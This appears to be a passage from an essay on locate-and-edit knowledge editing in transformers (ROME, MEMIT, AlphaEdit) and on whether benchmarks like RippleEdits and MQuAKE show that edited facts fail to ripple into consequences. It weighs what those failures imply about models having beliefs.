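On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect that Meng and colleagues give as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is expected, because the model computes its answer from those activations. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points, almost half the total effect.

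They then tested whether attention or the MLP blocks were responsible. Restoring the output of one block made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. Since no single block had much effect, the information probably builds up over several layers. Tracing therefore identifies a range of layers, and they chose the one layer to edit afterwards.

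Meng and colleagues found further evidence for the role of the MLP blocks by restoring the vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in a low layer then had little effect, while restoring it in a higher layer worked about as well as before. Holding attention fixed in the same way made much less difference. The low-layer vectors therefore seem to matter because of what the middle MLP blocks add to them.

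These are averages, and some facts don't follow the pattern. When the model recalled that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the important activations were at "Mitsubishi", not at "Electric". An edit at the last token of the name may miss facts like this one.

From the traces, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They tested this by editing a single layer, usually layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect. (Whether tracing finds the best place to edit is a separate question.)

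### An MLP block as a memory

An MLP block contains two weight matrices. The first, $W_{\text{in}}$, turns the running vector into a longer one, and a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ then adjusts each of its entries. The second, $W$, turns the result back into a vector of the original length, which the block adds to the residual stream. If $x$ is the running vector after rescaling, the block computes:

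$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad m = W k$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that such a block works as a memory in which each neuron is a separate entry. Each number in $k$ is one neuron's activation, and each neuron has its own column in $W$. On this account, a neuron activates on some pattern in the text, and its column makes the tokens that usually follow that pattern more likely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the block's output as the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the running vector has numbers.

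Meng and colleagues use the idea differently. For them, the key is the whole vector $k$ and the value is the whole output $m$. They treat $W$ as a linear associative memory, a model of memory from the 1970s, in which one matrix stores many pairs of keys and values by making the total error as small as possible:

$$W \text{ minimises } \sum_j \lVert W k_j - v_j \rVert^2$$

Unlike a database, a memory of this kind returns a value for every key, including keys that nobody stored, and returns similar values for similar keys.

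The words after "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt can't affect the key for that name, so the key should be nearly the same whichever fact the prompt is about. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) confirms this for GPT-J. When two edits concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The later edit also damaged the earlier one.

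The edited layer has one entry for the Eiffel Tower rather than one for each fact about it. To change the tower's city, an edit has to replace that entry's whole value vector while keeping the other information in it.

### The ROME update

ROME has to make $W$ send the subject's key $k_*$ to a new value $v_*$ while changing what other keys retrieve as little as possible. Let $\hat W = W + \Delta$ be the edited matrix, and let $r = v_* - W k_*$ be the gap between the value the key should retrieve and the one it retrieves now. The problem is then:

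$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = r$$

Meng and colleagues instead minimise the error on all the stored pairs. They assume that $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as possible, in which case the two problems have the same solution.

To solve it, introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of the constraint, and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero. This gives:

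$$\Delta\, C = \Lambda k_*^{T}, \qquad C = \sum_j k_j k_j^{T}$$

Multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$ gives $\Delta = \Lambda k_*^{T} C^{-1}$. The constraint $\Delta k_* = r$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the update is:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{r\, k_*^{T} C^{-1}}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The added matrix is a column, $r$, multiplied by a row. A matrix of this form has rank one, which gives ROME its name. The column determines what the edit adds to the output, and the row determines which keys trigger it.

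The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the keys, up to scale and without subtracting their mean. It records which directions the stored keys have in common, and its inverse steers the edit away from them. Nobody knows exactly which keys training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that the model computed on Wikipedia text, sampled from all tokens, not only names.

The remaining step is to choose $k_*$ and $v_*$. To compute $k_*$, ROME puts short random texts before the subject's name, records the key at the name's last token each time, and averages the keys. This makes $k_*$ depend less on what comes before the name.

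For $v_*$, they searched by gradient descent for a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if the MLP block put it out at the subject's last token. Apart from a weighting constant, the search minimises:

$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\Vert\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P$ gives the model's normal probabilities and $P_z$ its probabilities with $z$ in place. The new object $o_*$ is "Rome", the prompt $p$ is "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the random texts placed before it. Minimizing the first term makes "Rome" likely. The second term measures how far $z$ moves the model's predictions for another prompt $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a". The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if $L$ falls to 0.05, when "Rome" has a probability of about 95%.

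Only the second term protects the other information the vector holds about the tower, and it covers only what kind of thing the tower is. Even that information can be lost in an edit. After an edit that made Microsoft the creator of *Sonic Drift 2*, a video game, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J, the larger model, still treated it as a game after the same edit.

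### A worked example

For any key $k$, the edited matrix returns the old value plus some fraction $\beta$ of the change:

$$\hat W k = W k + \beta(k)\, r, \qquad \beta(k) = \frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

If every key has length 1 and $C$ is the identity matrix, $\beta(k)$ is simply the cosine similarity between $k$ and $k_*$.

Suppose that keys have three entries and values have two, one for Paris and one for Rome. The original matrix and the edit are:

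$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.734 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = r k_*^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris, $(1, 0)$, to Rome, $(0, 1)$, so $r = (-1, 1)$.

| Text | Key | Cosine with $k_*$ | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel Tower" | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0), Paris | (0, 1), Rome |
| "Colosseum" | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1), Rome | (0, 1), Rome |
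| A description of the tower that leaves out its name | (0.3, 0, 0.954) | 0.3 | (1, 0), Paris | (0.7, 0.3), still mostly Paris |

The Colosseum's key is orthogonal to $k_*$, so the edit doesn't affect it. The description receives 30% of the change, which is not enough to replace the old answer. A prompt such as "the iron tower that opened in 1889" has different last tokens from "Eiffel Tower", so the model may not give them similar keys. This would explain why the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue appeared when the prompt named her but not when it described her. The model might also identify whom a description refers to only after the edited layer, too late for the edit to act.

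The example also shows a weakness in the argument from failed consequences. $W$ is the only place that stores the tower's location, yet the description still retrieves Paris after the edit, because the edit left the third column of $W$ unchanged. The old answer may survive only because the edit changed what one key retrieves from a store that many keys use, so its survival doesn't show that the fact is also stored elsewhere in the network. Anyone who argues that "the site" was never the store has to say whether the site is the whole matrix or only the part that the edit changed.

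Real models behave somewhat like the example. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity in the formula above for Llama 2, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rewording the subject, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally lowered the score to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. When 512 tokens of unrelated text preceded the prompt, the score ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

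The effect on answers was smaller than those scores suggest. With ROME on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the new object was the model's top answer for every original prompt and for 61% of prompts with a reworded subject. The search for $v_*$ probably explains much of the smaller effect. It continues well past the point where the new answer overtakes the old one, so a fraction of the change can be enough to switch the answer. Keeping the subject and rewording the rest of the prompt also lowered success, to 63.8%, so the key at the subject's name can't explain all the failures.

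Yan and colleagues also found the opposite problem, where an edit affects some unrelated texts because their keys are close to the subject's. One of the closest keys to Michael Jordan's came from a passage about basketball that ended in "Kobe". The edit to "cheese" that shifted the model's answers about cheddar and gouda may have spread in the same way.

### How researchers measured success

Meng and colleagues built a dataset, CounterFact, of 21,919 false facts to insert, each with prompts for testing the result. It provides the three standard measures of an edit. Let $o_*$ be the new object and $o_c$ the correct one:

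- Efficacy is the share of edits after which $P(o_*) > P(o_c)$ on the prompt used for the edit.
- The paraphrase score is the share of reworded prompts on which $P(o_*) > P(o_c)$.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which $P(o_c) > P(o_*)$. After the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome, for example, the Louvre should stay in Paris.

ROME's scores, in percent, come from 2022 and from models of 2019 and 2021, which are far weaker than current ones:

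| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL with ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J with ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

No other method tested did well on both paraphrases and specificity. For example, ordinary finetuning of one layer in GPT-2 XL reached 87.9% on paraphrases but lowered specificity to 40.4%.

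These measures are lenient because each compares only two answers, so an edit can succeed even if the model gives a third answer a higher probability than either. On zsRE, another set of facts, an answer counts only if it is the model's top choice. Meng and colleagues report that ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for paraphrases on this set. Specificity was 24.2%, the same as before the edit, because the unedited model got only about a quarter of the unrelated facts right.

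In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompts and 62.7 on paraphrases. It still led on nearly all paraphrases.

More importantly for the question of belief, CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name. An edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow is tested with prompts such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", which reword the relation. The key at the name stays much the same, so a score of 96.4% is little evidence of how the edit performs on prompts that describe the subject instead of naming it.

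CounterFact includes a looser test of consequences. Researchers have the edited model write freely from prompts that draw on the new fact indirectly, then measure how closely its vocabulary matches Wikipedia articles about subjects that the new object is actually true of. ROME raised this score in GPT-2 XL from 31.9 to 41.9. After one edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. A text could score well on shared vocabulary without getting any particular consequence right, but in this example the model combined the new location with something else it had learned.

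Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention weights in a late layer, again to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model completed the original prompt with "Rome" but, when asked what the tower was, described it as a symbol of France. The model with the ROME edit described it as the symbol of Rome. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that ROME changes something earlier and more widely used than the final word choice.

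### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME makes one edit at a time, and the damage adds up. In GPT-J it worked well for up to 10 edits and was getting worse by 32. To edit thousands of facts, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, dropped the requirement that each new key retrieve exactly its new value. MEMIT instead minimises the combined error on old and new facts. Its update to one layer is:

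$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $R$ are their new values minus their current values. $C_0$ is the average of $k k^{T}$ over the sampled keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how heavily the old facts are weighted. For a single new fact, this update is ROME's update multiplied by $a/(1+a)$, where $a = k_*^{T} C_0^{-1} k_*$.

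MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply about a sixth of the required change, recomputes the activations, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains. It continues this way through layer 8, which supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for paraphrases and 73.7% for specificity. ROME scored about 50% on all three, no better than guessing between the two answers.

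Failed ripples are hard to repair by adding the consequences to the same batch, with one edit that places the tower in Rome and another that places it in Italy. Both edits have the same subject and therefore nearly the same key, but their values differ. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) calls this a key collision and identifies it as the cause of MEMIT's poor results on several facts about one subject. MEMIT handles thousands of unrelated facts better than a few related ones.

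AlphaEdit restricts the update further. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from a matrix $K_0$ whose columns are the keys of 100,000 fact triples sampled from Wikipedia. They look for directions that these keys don't use, and they allow the edit to respond only to those directions. The steps are:

1. Compute $K_0 K_0^{T}$ and find its eigenvectors.
2. Keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01. An eigenvalue of zero would mean that no sampled key has any component in that direction, but exact zeros are rare in practice.
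3. Put these eigenvectors side by side in a matrix $\hat U$ and form $P = \hat U \hat U^{T}$, which removes everything outside the unused directions.
4. Solve for the edit $\tilde\Delta P$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W + \tilde\Delta P) K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

The columns of $V_1$ are the new values, and the columns of $K_p$ are the keys of facts from earlier edits. The first term inserts the new facts, the second keeps the edit small, and the third protects the earlier edits. The sampled facts need no term, because $\tilde\Delta P K_0$ is zero, or nearly zero because of the cut-off.

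This protection could weaken ripple effects. Suppose the protected keys are those of the Colosseum and the description in the worked example. The edit can then respond only to the direction at right angles to both, which is $(0.954, 0, -0.3)$. "Eiffel Tower" has a large component in that direction, so the edit can still move it to Rome. But the description receives none of the change, whereas ROME would have given it 30%. Whether this happens in a real model depends on which keys the sample covers, because the method cannot distinguish facts that should stay the same from facts that should follow the edit.

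AlphaEdit does very well on the standard measures. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, in batches of 100, it scored 98.9% for efficacy, 94.2% for paraphrases and 67.9% for specificity. MEMIT's efficacy under the same conditions was 65.7%. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained almost the same scores for AlphaEdit, but found that its efficacy fell to about 49% by 5,000 edits in all four models they tested. It later recovered in GPT-J, for reasons they couldn't establish. The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers have a different structure.

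Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits, when the probability scores matched the original paper's. They couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. Either way, high scores for efficacy and paraphrases don't guarantee that the model can use the new fact in a sentence.

### What the objective leaves out

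ROME aims to make the subject's key retrieve the new value while changing what other keys retrieve as little as possible. MEMIT extends this objective to many facts, and AlphaEdit adds protection for other facts. None of the three objectives includes a term for the tower's country, how to get there, or what now stands in Paris. Meng and colleagues note in the MEMIT paper that MEMIT, like ROME, needs a separate edit for the same fact in reverse.

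When a consequence does follow, as with Loch Lomond, it is because later parts of the network use the new value much as they used the old one. The objective may even penalise such consequences. If the key for "the famous tower in Paris" is among the stored keys, then a change in what it retrieves counts as a disturbance to minimise, just as a change to the Louvre's location would. An edit could therefore satisfy every condition in the objective while the model still answers "France" when asked which country the tower is in.

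## Which consequences should follow, and how many do

The editing methods aren't designed to update the consequences of an edited fact, so only a test can show whether any follow. The tester first has to decide which other facts should change, and some of those decisions affect what a failure can show about belief.

### The ripple effect and its six criteria

Cohen and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as a set of fact triples and an edit as a change to one of them:

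$$\mathcal{K} = \{(e_i, r_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad \delta : (e, r, o) \to (e, r, o^*)$$

Here $e$ is the subject, $r$ the relation and $o$ the object. The ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete so that $\mathcal{K}$ describes the world as it would be after the edit. Its size, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$, is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it changes the Colosseum's country, the language people speak in Rome and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince one more sibling changes very few.

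"The world as it would be after the edit" is not always well defined. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it may have been moved there or built there in 1889, and it was once in Paris only if it was moved. Cohen and colleagues avoid most such questions by testing only facts within two steps of the edit and by writing rules for what follows from each relation. They use six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

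| Kind of fact | Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict consequence | Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition | Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Composition | Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now counts |
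| Renaming | Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Should stay put | Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Should stay put | Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Strict consequences follow from what the relation means. "Sibling" is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's. Location is transitive, so a tower in Rome is in Italy. But that inference also requires the fact that Rome is in Italy, so it is hard to separate from a composition. Egan's example suggested a weaker premise 1, that only the most closely tied consequences must change. This version would cover the sibling case and probably not much more of the table.

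Not every rule is as strict as the name "logical generalisation" implies. Under one rule, siblings share a mother, which is false of many half-siblings. This rule also doesn't justify the last row of the table. If Prince and Carminowe must have the same mother, one of the two mothers has to change, but the test requires Prince's to stay the same. A model that changed Prince's mother would be just as consistent but would fail the test.

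The two kinds of composition differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In Compositionality I it is the first step, as in the question of which country contains the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Compositionality II it is the second step, and the prompt describes the edited subject without using the name that triggers a ROME edit.

Some of the tests are also easier to pass by accident. In subject aliasing and Compositionality II, the right answer is the new object itself, so a model that output "Carminowe" whenever Prince came up would do well on both. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) report that in their sample of Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, the answer appears word for word in the edit for 1,373 of the 2,959 questions about facts that should change.

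### RippleEdits

That benchmark, RippleEdits, takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. It contains 4,000 edits in three groups:

- *Recent* has 2,000 true facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022, too late for the models to have learned them.
- *Random* has 1,000 false facts about subjects that range from well known to obscure.
- *Popular* has 1,000 false facts about subjects with some of the most-viewed pages on Wikipedia.

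Each false answer is of the same type as the true one, so a country gets another city as its capital. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model already had the relevant knowledge. For example, if an edit changed a subject's parent, they checked that the model could name the new parent's children before asking it about the subject's siblings. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain a failure, but the model may still have been unable to combine the two facts.

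The tests covered ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an older method that trains a second network to turn an ordinary finetuning step into a more local change of weights. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and the first LLaMA, which date from 2019 to early 2023 and are far weaker than the models people use now. Average accuracy over the criteria ranged from 38% to 66%, and ROME's average rose with model size. In-context edits, which state the new fact in the prompt, did better.

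For GPT-2 XL, the scores on four of the criteria, averaged over the three groups of edits, were as follows, in percent:

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The most surprising scores are for relation specificity, which covers facts that are unrelated to the edit and that the model answered correctly before it. After a ROME edit, the model got these wrong about as often as it got two-step questions wrong. We should expect some of this damage, because ROME does little to protect other information about the subject. But a missed consequence may then come from a general loss of information about the subject, and needn't show whether the model draws inferences from the new fact.

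Subject aliasing was the exception, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. This is higher than the 61% Yan and colleagues found for reworded subjects in Llama 2, but differences in scoring probably explain some of the gap. RippleEdits excludes failed edits and accepts the right answer anywhere in the next 20 tokens, while Yan and colleagues required it to be the model's top choice.

With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was much lower for popular subjects (5.5%) than for random ones (53.8%). Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because edits to popular subjects are more severe. A popular subject in the benchmark has about 115 Wikidata facts on average and a random one about 13, so there are more facts to keep consistent with the edit. A model may also have learned many consequences about a famous subject directly from text, without deriving them. The two scores aren't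 fully comparable, though, because GPT-J had the knowledge needed for about three quarters of the questions about popular subjects and only a third of those about random ones. The scores for random subjects therefore cover a much more selective set of questions.

### How the answers went wrong

A score counts every wrong answer alike, but the five readings of a failed ripple predict different wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues took 200 failures for each of three models after ROME edits and sorted them by hand:

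| Model | Old answer remained | Model abstained | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

"Abstained" means that the model wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery". "Noise" means a wrong object or unrelated text.

Only the first column contains the kind of failure that the argument from failed consequences describes, where an edit moves the tower to Rome but the model still places it in France. An old answer that survives must come from something the edit left unchanged. This could be a second store, the content behind a retrieval pathway, or an old association under an override that was too weak on that prompt. A failed inference could also leave the old answer in place, if the model had learned "the Eiffel Tower is in France" as a separate fact and didn't update it after the edit. So the old answer is evidence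 that the edit was incomplete, but it is weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

Abstentions are harder to explain if the model has an intact second copy of the fact, because it should then use that copy and say "France". An answer of "unknown" fits better with the possibility that the edit removed an old belief without creating a usable new one, in which case the original weights might have held the belief after all. It is also compatible with an override that suppresses the old answer but gives the later layers nothing they can use. On either account, the edited site influenced the consequence as well as the target fact.

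Noise includes two kinds of wrong answer that should be counted separately. One is the new object in the wrong place, such as answering "Rome" to a question about the tower's country, which is what an override would produce. The other is a wrong answer unrelated to the edit, which suggests damage and doesn't favour any reading. Cohen and colleagues don't give separate figures, but Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, does for models that learned the new fact by finetuning. Of those models' wrong answers to two-step questions, 25% to 56% were the new object.

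The table may understate how often old answers persist. When a fact should stay put, the old answer is correct, so a failure can only be an abstention or noise. If the sample covers all six criteria, as it seems to, these failures lower the percentages in the first column. If they made up a third of the sample, the old answer would account for about 31% to 40% of the failures on facts that should have changed, which is still a minority.

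Premise 3 is that what depends on *p* does not change. In most of these failures it did change, but to something wrong. A defender can reword the premise as "what depends on *p* does not change *correctly*". To keep the argument valid, the defender must then reword premise 1 to match, so that any change to a belief, however crude, produces the correct new consequences. That is hard to accept, because brain damage can destroy a belief without putting a coherent one in its place. We would not conclude from this that the damaged tissue had played no part in the belief.

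### Chains of several facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains. They built chains of two to four linked facts from Wikidata and kept only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. They then changed one or more of the facts and asked a question whose answer depends on the whole chain. In one example, an edit makes the engineer James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. Before the edits the answer was Emeryville, where Pixar is based, and afterwards it should be Beijing.

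Each chain has three wordings of its question, and one right answer out of three is enough. Zhong and colleagues asked for a direct answer and also tried chain-of-thought prompting, where worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out the intermediate facts first. The results for GPT-J, in percent, were:

| Model | Recalled every fact in the chain | Direct answer | With written steps |
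|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |

They conclude that the methods are "hard coding" new facts into the model instead of integrating them. They later corrected the set of questions because some edits conflicted with one another. Those conflicts probably matter less here, since these figures come from editing the facts for one question at a time.

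The unedited GPT-J in the first row knew every fact in every chain but answered only 40.5% of the questions. If a state had to produce its multi-step consequences reliably to be a belief, most of the facts GPT-J learned in training would not count as beliefs either, and the argument would rule out more than its defender intends. The edited models should therefore be compared with 40.5% rather than 100%. By that measure, ROME kept less than a fifth of the model's ability to answer directly, which is still a severe loss.

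When the model wrote out its steps, it kept about half. The failed-inference reading predicts an improvement of this kind because writing the steps down completes part of the inference. The retrieval-pathway reading also predicts it, because once the model has written "University of Glasgow", the text names the subject of the second edit, and that subject's key can retrieve Beijing. So we can't tell from the improvement whether the model had a belief that it failed to reason from or only a response to a name.

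Zhong and colleagues also built a set of real changes, such as a new British prime minister, from two versions of Wikidata two years apart. ROME did even worse on this set. GPT-J answered 34.3% of the questions before editing and 0.3% after, although it recalled all the single facts in 97.7% of cases. When the edited model wrote out its steps, it scored 11.3%. With MEND, which is not a locate-and-edit method, it scored 38.2% with written steps, against 46.8% for the unedited model. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND happens to suit a few of the relations in this set, such as "head of state".

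### Changes that should not have happened

In an earlier study, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues looked at single entailed claims. They trained models of about 100 million parameters to judge statements true or false. In some pairs of statements, the first entailed the second, as "A viper is a vertebrate" entails "A viper has a brain". When a model misjudged the first statement, they changed its answer to the correct one, using either ordinary gradient steps or a trained network that proposes the change, and then checked its answer to the second. Neither editing method is a locate-and-edit method.

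Before the correction, the model was right about the entailed statement in 58.3% of these cases. This rose to 75.5% after a correction with the paper's own method and to 72.5% with plain gradient steps. Consequences did follow to some extent, even in very small models, though random guessing would get half of these questions right. After ten corrections in a row, the figure for plain gradient steps fell to 61.3%.

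Even before editing, the models were not very consistent. When a model accepted that a viper is a vertebrate, it correctly accepted that a viper has a brain 85.6% of the time. But when it denied that a viper has a brain, it denied that a viper is a vertebrate, as logic requires, only 16.5% of the time. Hase and colleagues take this as limited evidence of belief and treat belief as a matter of degree. For the argument from failed consequences, the inconsistency is another sign that tests of edited facts need a baseline from unedited facts.

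Hase and colleagues also mapped which answers depend on which by flipping the model's answer to each statement in turn and recording every other answer that changed. In a set of 8,642 statements, flipping any one of the most influential 5% changed the answers to more than 3,000 others, and they could see no reason for most of the connections. A count of changed answers would have made these models look highly integrated, even though nearly all of the changes were accidental.

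Locate-and-edit methods have the same problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used RippleEdits to test GPT-J on both facts that should change after an edit and nearby facts that should not. ROME correctly updated 60% of the facts that should have changed, but damaged 66% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which adds protection for other facts, correctly updated 67% but damaged 71%. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more when their keys were close to the edit's key. Facts that should have changed had the best results when their keys were moderately close. These are correlations, but they fit the account that an edit spreads to similar keys regardless of which facts follow from it.

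Thibodeau tested GPT-2 much less systematically, using a handful of hand-written prompts with no benchmark or overall scores, and the results sometimes depended on the wording. Still, most of the prompts fall under one of the six criteria. Those that describe Jeff Bezos and Danielle Darrieux instead of naming them are cases of Compositionality II, and the reversed questions about the tower resemble logical generalisation. Using "fromage" for "cheese" is a renaming, and the edit did not carry over to it, although scores for aliasing on RippleEdits are high. This is possibly because an alias such as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the original name, while "fromage" shares only its meaning with "cheese".

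### Newer models

All the results so far come from models that are several generations old, and ROME's scores on RippleEdits improved with size, so the failures might have disappeared in the meantime. They haven't. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a test of MEMIT on LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, two families of models from 2024, with 100 edits to popular subjects. Accuracy on logical generalisation was 19% for LLaMA-3 and 6% for Qwen2.5, which is close to ROME's 5.5% on GPT-J. Compositionality I came to 45% and 39%, and aliasing to 100% for both. (Only 44% of the edits to LLaMA-3 succeeded in the first place, so its scores rest on few cases.)

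Liu and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters, and separated out the questions a model can answer by copying from the edit. On the remaining questions, the editing method MEMIT made little difference, raising accuracy from 9.2% to 12.7%. Even putting the fact in the prompt raised it only to 22.4%. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, they kept questions that the model had no way to answer. A model that has never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the siblings of the British prime minister, even if it has learned that he is prime minister.

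Newer work has also found a failure that involves no inference from the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asks edited models whether a statement of the new fact, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", is true or false. Every method did much worse at this than at producing the word "English". Agreeing with a statement is about the most basic thing a believer does, and none of the six criteria tests for it. The result also fits the worry that an edit mostly makes one word more likely after a name, since that word can't be the answer to a true-or-false question.

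The most informative results on newer models come from Shi, who applied AlphaEdit to three of them and compared two-step questions about edited facts with the same kind of question about facts that nobody had edited. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| AlphaEdit, edited fact in the first step | 53 | 46 | 48 |
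| AlphaEdit, edited fact in the second step | 9 | 6 | 12 |

When the edited fact came first, the edited models did almost as well as the unedited ones. For example, an edit might change a person's citizenship, and the question might then ask for the head of state of that person's country. Both edited and unedited models failed about half the time. According to the table of readings, we should expect this if the edit changed the belief and the model was simply unreliable at drawing consequences from it. But the scoring is generous, since it accepts the right name anywhere in a short answer to either of two versions of the question. And of the chains that the model had answered correctly with its original facts, the edited model got between 60% and 66% right, so the edit did impair the model somewhat.

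When the edited fact came second, the edit almost never affected the answer. These questions describe the edited subject without naming it, as in Compositionality II. He et al. found the same asymmetry with ROME on GPT-J, so it has persisted across a change of method and several years of better models.

Shi's results for finetuning show the opposite pattern. Finetuning on the new fact and a few paraphrases scored about 30% on questions where the edited fact comes first, well below AlphaEdit. It scored 81% to 89% on questions where the edited fact comes last and the answer is the new object itself. Both experiments started from the same original weights. If the two methods still fail on different consequences, the pattern of failures depends heavily on how the method writes the new fact. Step 4 of the argument is about the original weights, so failures that change with the method are poor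 evidence for it.

Much less is known about reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. Qwen3-8B can do this, but Shi limited its answers on these questions to ten tokens, which left no room for it. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing directly whether written steps still help. It uses a recent kind of model with a separate memory, in which short strings of tokens look up stored vectors, and edits only that memory. On MQuAKE with written steps, its edits gave nearly three times the accuracy of the best other method. The dependence on names is part of such a model's design, because an edited entry has an effect only when its string appears in the text, and writing out the steps can make it appear.

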